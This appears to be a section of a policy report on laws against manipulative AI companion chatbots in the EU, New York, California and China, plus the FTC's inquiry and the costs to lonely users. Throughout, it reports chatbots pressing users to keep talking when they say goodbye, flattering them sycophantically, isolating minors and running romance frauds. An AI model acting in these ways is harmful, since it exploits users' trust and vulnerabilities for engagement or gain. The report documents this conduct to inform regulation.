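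The threshold is also high, since it concerns large-scale harm. The 2026 version added lower thresholds for some other dangers, such as biological weapons, but not for manipulation. A model that ran thousands of romance frauds by itself might qualify, but one that helped a few hundred workers write better messages probably wouldn't, and neither would a companion app's tricks when users say goodbye. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a generally favourable review, objects that the framework still relies on the company's internal judgement, with limited outside accountability.

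### The EU's ban on manipulation

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI that uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. It also bans AI that exploits people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Companies that break either ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

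For the first ban to apply, a system must meet all of these conditions:

1. It uses one of the listed techniques.
2. The technique aims to distort someone's behaviour materially, or has that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. The person therefore takes a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
4. The decision causes significant harm to them or others, or is reasonably likely to.

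The second ban also requires a material distortion of behaviour and actual or likely significant harm. A company can violate either ban without meaning to distort anyone's behaviour, because the effect is enough.

The requirement of significant harm matters most for companion apps. The most effective reply to a farewell in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment was arguably manipulative, but the minute and a half that users lost is not a significant harm. The Act's recitals, which explain how to interpret it, recognise that harm can accumulate over time. A regulator could therefore argue that the same tactic caused significant harm if it was repeated every night on someone who then lost sleep or neglected their friends. The regulator would need evidence from months of use, but the published trials last only weeks.

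The Act does not list loneliness as a vulnerability. Its recitals give extreme poverty and membership of an ethnic or religious minority as examples of "a specific social or economic situation". A recent bereavement might also count. Childhood clearly counts as a vulnerability, so regulators have a stronger basis under the Act for acting against a chatbot that isolates a 13-year-old than against one that isolates a widower.

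Romance baiting meets every condition of the Article 5 ban if an AI system conducts the deception, because victims lose their savings. But fraud was already a crime, and fines based on turnover are unlikely to deter a scam compound in Myanmar. There seems to be no published evidence on whether the ban has changed how any chatbot behaves.

### Reminders, breaks and age limits

New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025. It covers systems that simulate a sustained human relationship by remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters. This is close to a description of conversational responsiveness. The law doesn't forbid these behaviors, but companies must tell users they are not talking to a human at the start of a conversation (though they need not do so more than once a day) and at least every three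 hours while it continues. Companies must also try to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer the user to a crisis service. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

California's SB 243 took effect in January 2026. Companies must disclose that a companion chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a protocol for dealing with suicide and self-harm. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. It must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for minors or directly telling them to engage in sexual conduct. People injured by a violation can sue.

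An early draft of SB 243 would also have required companies to stop chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging people to use them more. Legislators removed this requirement before the bill passed, so the law doesn't prohibit a chatbot from hinting that it has one more thing to say, which the draft might have done. The restriction on sexual content is also narrow. A chatbot that plays a child's boyfriend for months may not violate it if the chatbot doesn't produce sexual images or explicitly urge the child to engage in sexual conduct.

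The evidence gives little reason to expect much from reminders that a chatbot is an AI. In Cheng and colleagues' work, advice influenced people just as much when they thought it came from an AI. Participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial knew they were talking to a chatbot and became attached to it anyway. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo have argued that repeatedly reminding isolated people that the only one who listens to them isn't real could make them feel worse.

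The three-hour interval is also so long that the short daily conversations in Kirk and colleagues' trial would never have triggered a reminder. Even for heavy users, a suggestion to stop may do little. In 2019, China imposed a much stronger limit, restricting minors to 90 minutes of online gaming on most days. David Zendle and colleagues (2023) analysed billions of hours of play and found no credible evidence that heavy gaming had fallen. But their data couldn't separate minors from adults, so they could have missed a real effect on children.

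A crisis referral is easier to defend, since it burdens users very little and could save a life. But there is little evidence on how often people who receive one from a chatbot go on to seek help. From July 2027, companies must report to California how many referrals they make, but these counts won't show what users do afterwards.

Age limits have the most direct effect on harm to minors, but only if companies know who is a minor. Character.AI bans minors from open-ended chats, but they can allegedly get around the ban by entering a false date of birth. In January 2026, OpenAI began estimating users' ages from how they use ChatGPT, and it applies stricter settings to accounts that seem to belong to minors. A chatbot that processes detailed information about its users should be able to estimate their ages well, but this requires the company to examine children's conversations more closely.

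China's rules on human-like interactive AI go furthest in regulating the relationship between user and AI. The country's internet regulator published a draft in December 2025, and a final version took effect in July 2026. The draft barred companies from designing a service to replace social contact, control users' psychology or make them addicted. It required a reminder after two hours of continuous use and a human to take over if a user threatened suicide. It also required a guardian's consent before minors could use a service for emotional companionship, and barred services from imitating an elderly user's relatives.

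The draft also required an easy way to leave and forbade companies to obstruct users by continuing the conversation. This addresses the replies that De Freitas and colleagues studied and, unlike the EU's ban, doesn't require proof of significant harm. Researchers could repeat the 200 simulated goodbyes on Chinese apps to see whether Chinese companies comply.

The US Federal Trade Commission is studying AI companions but has so far set no rules for them. In September 2025 it ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they make money from engagement, how they test their companions for harm and how they enforce age limits. The FTC can issue such orders to study an industry without accusing anyone, so the inquiry doesn't restrict what the companies do. It could still reveal whether a company rewards its model for longer conversations.

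| Law | Fraud by outsiders | Tactics to keep users talking | Harm to minors |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 5 | Covered on paper, but hard to enforce abroad | Covered only if significant harm is likely | Covers exploitation of age, if significant harm is likely |
| New York | Not covered | Reminders only | Crisis referrals and reminders, as for adults |
| California | Not covered | Reminders to known minors only | Breaks, crisis referrals and limits on sexual content |
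| China (2025 draft) | Aimed at providers, not at fraudsters who use their tools | Bars obstructing an exit | Guardian's consent and special settings |

The state laws don't cover fraud because they regulate companies that offer companion chatbots. A fraudster who uses a chatbot sends its messages through an ordinary dating site or messaging app, where the victim doesn't see the chatbot and no company has to disclose it.

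### What lonely users might lose

The main objection to making chatbots less warm is that some people need the warmth. An AI companion can ease loneliness for a while and is available at any hour. In *I thought AI's constant praise was annoying*, Caddy (2026) quotes a user who finds the praise sycophantic but says it gives them "dopamine hits". Restrictions could take away something such people value without giving them human company instead.

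Changing a companion can also hurt people directly. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports a study in which some users grieved when an update changed their companion's personality. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, so many users protested that the company restored it for paying customers within days.

One reply is that the comfort doesn't seem to last and that human company helps more. That is a stronger argument for the new university students in the texting experiment, who were surrounded by potential friends, than for a housebound widower. Averages from trials of the general public may not apply to him. If someone has no one else to talk to, a few hours of relief each evening may still be worthwhile.

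Another reply is that most of the measures don't restrict warmth. A chatbot can refer someone to a crisis line kindly or let them leave without pressing them to stay, and Cheng and colleagues found that a friendly tone did no detectable harm in itself. The measures may still make chatbots less warm if developers can't separate warmth from sycophancy well. When Ogasawara and colleagues steered a small model away from sycophancy, it also became much colder.

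Users' grief at losing AI companions supports both sides, since it shows that people value these relationships and also how much power a company has over those who depend on one. This grief is a good reason to warn users before changing a companion and to make the change gradually. It is a weaker reason never to change one, since users may also greatly miss a harmful companion.

The argument has already influenced legislation on children. In October 2025, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed AB 1064, a stricter bill than SB 243. It would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that could foreseeably encourage self-harm, for example, or put validating a child's beliefs ahead of accuracy or the child's safety. Newsom feared that such broad restrictions would amount to a total ban for minors. Current models side with their users so often that few companies could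 have promised their chatbots would never do so with a child.
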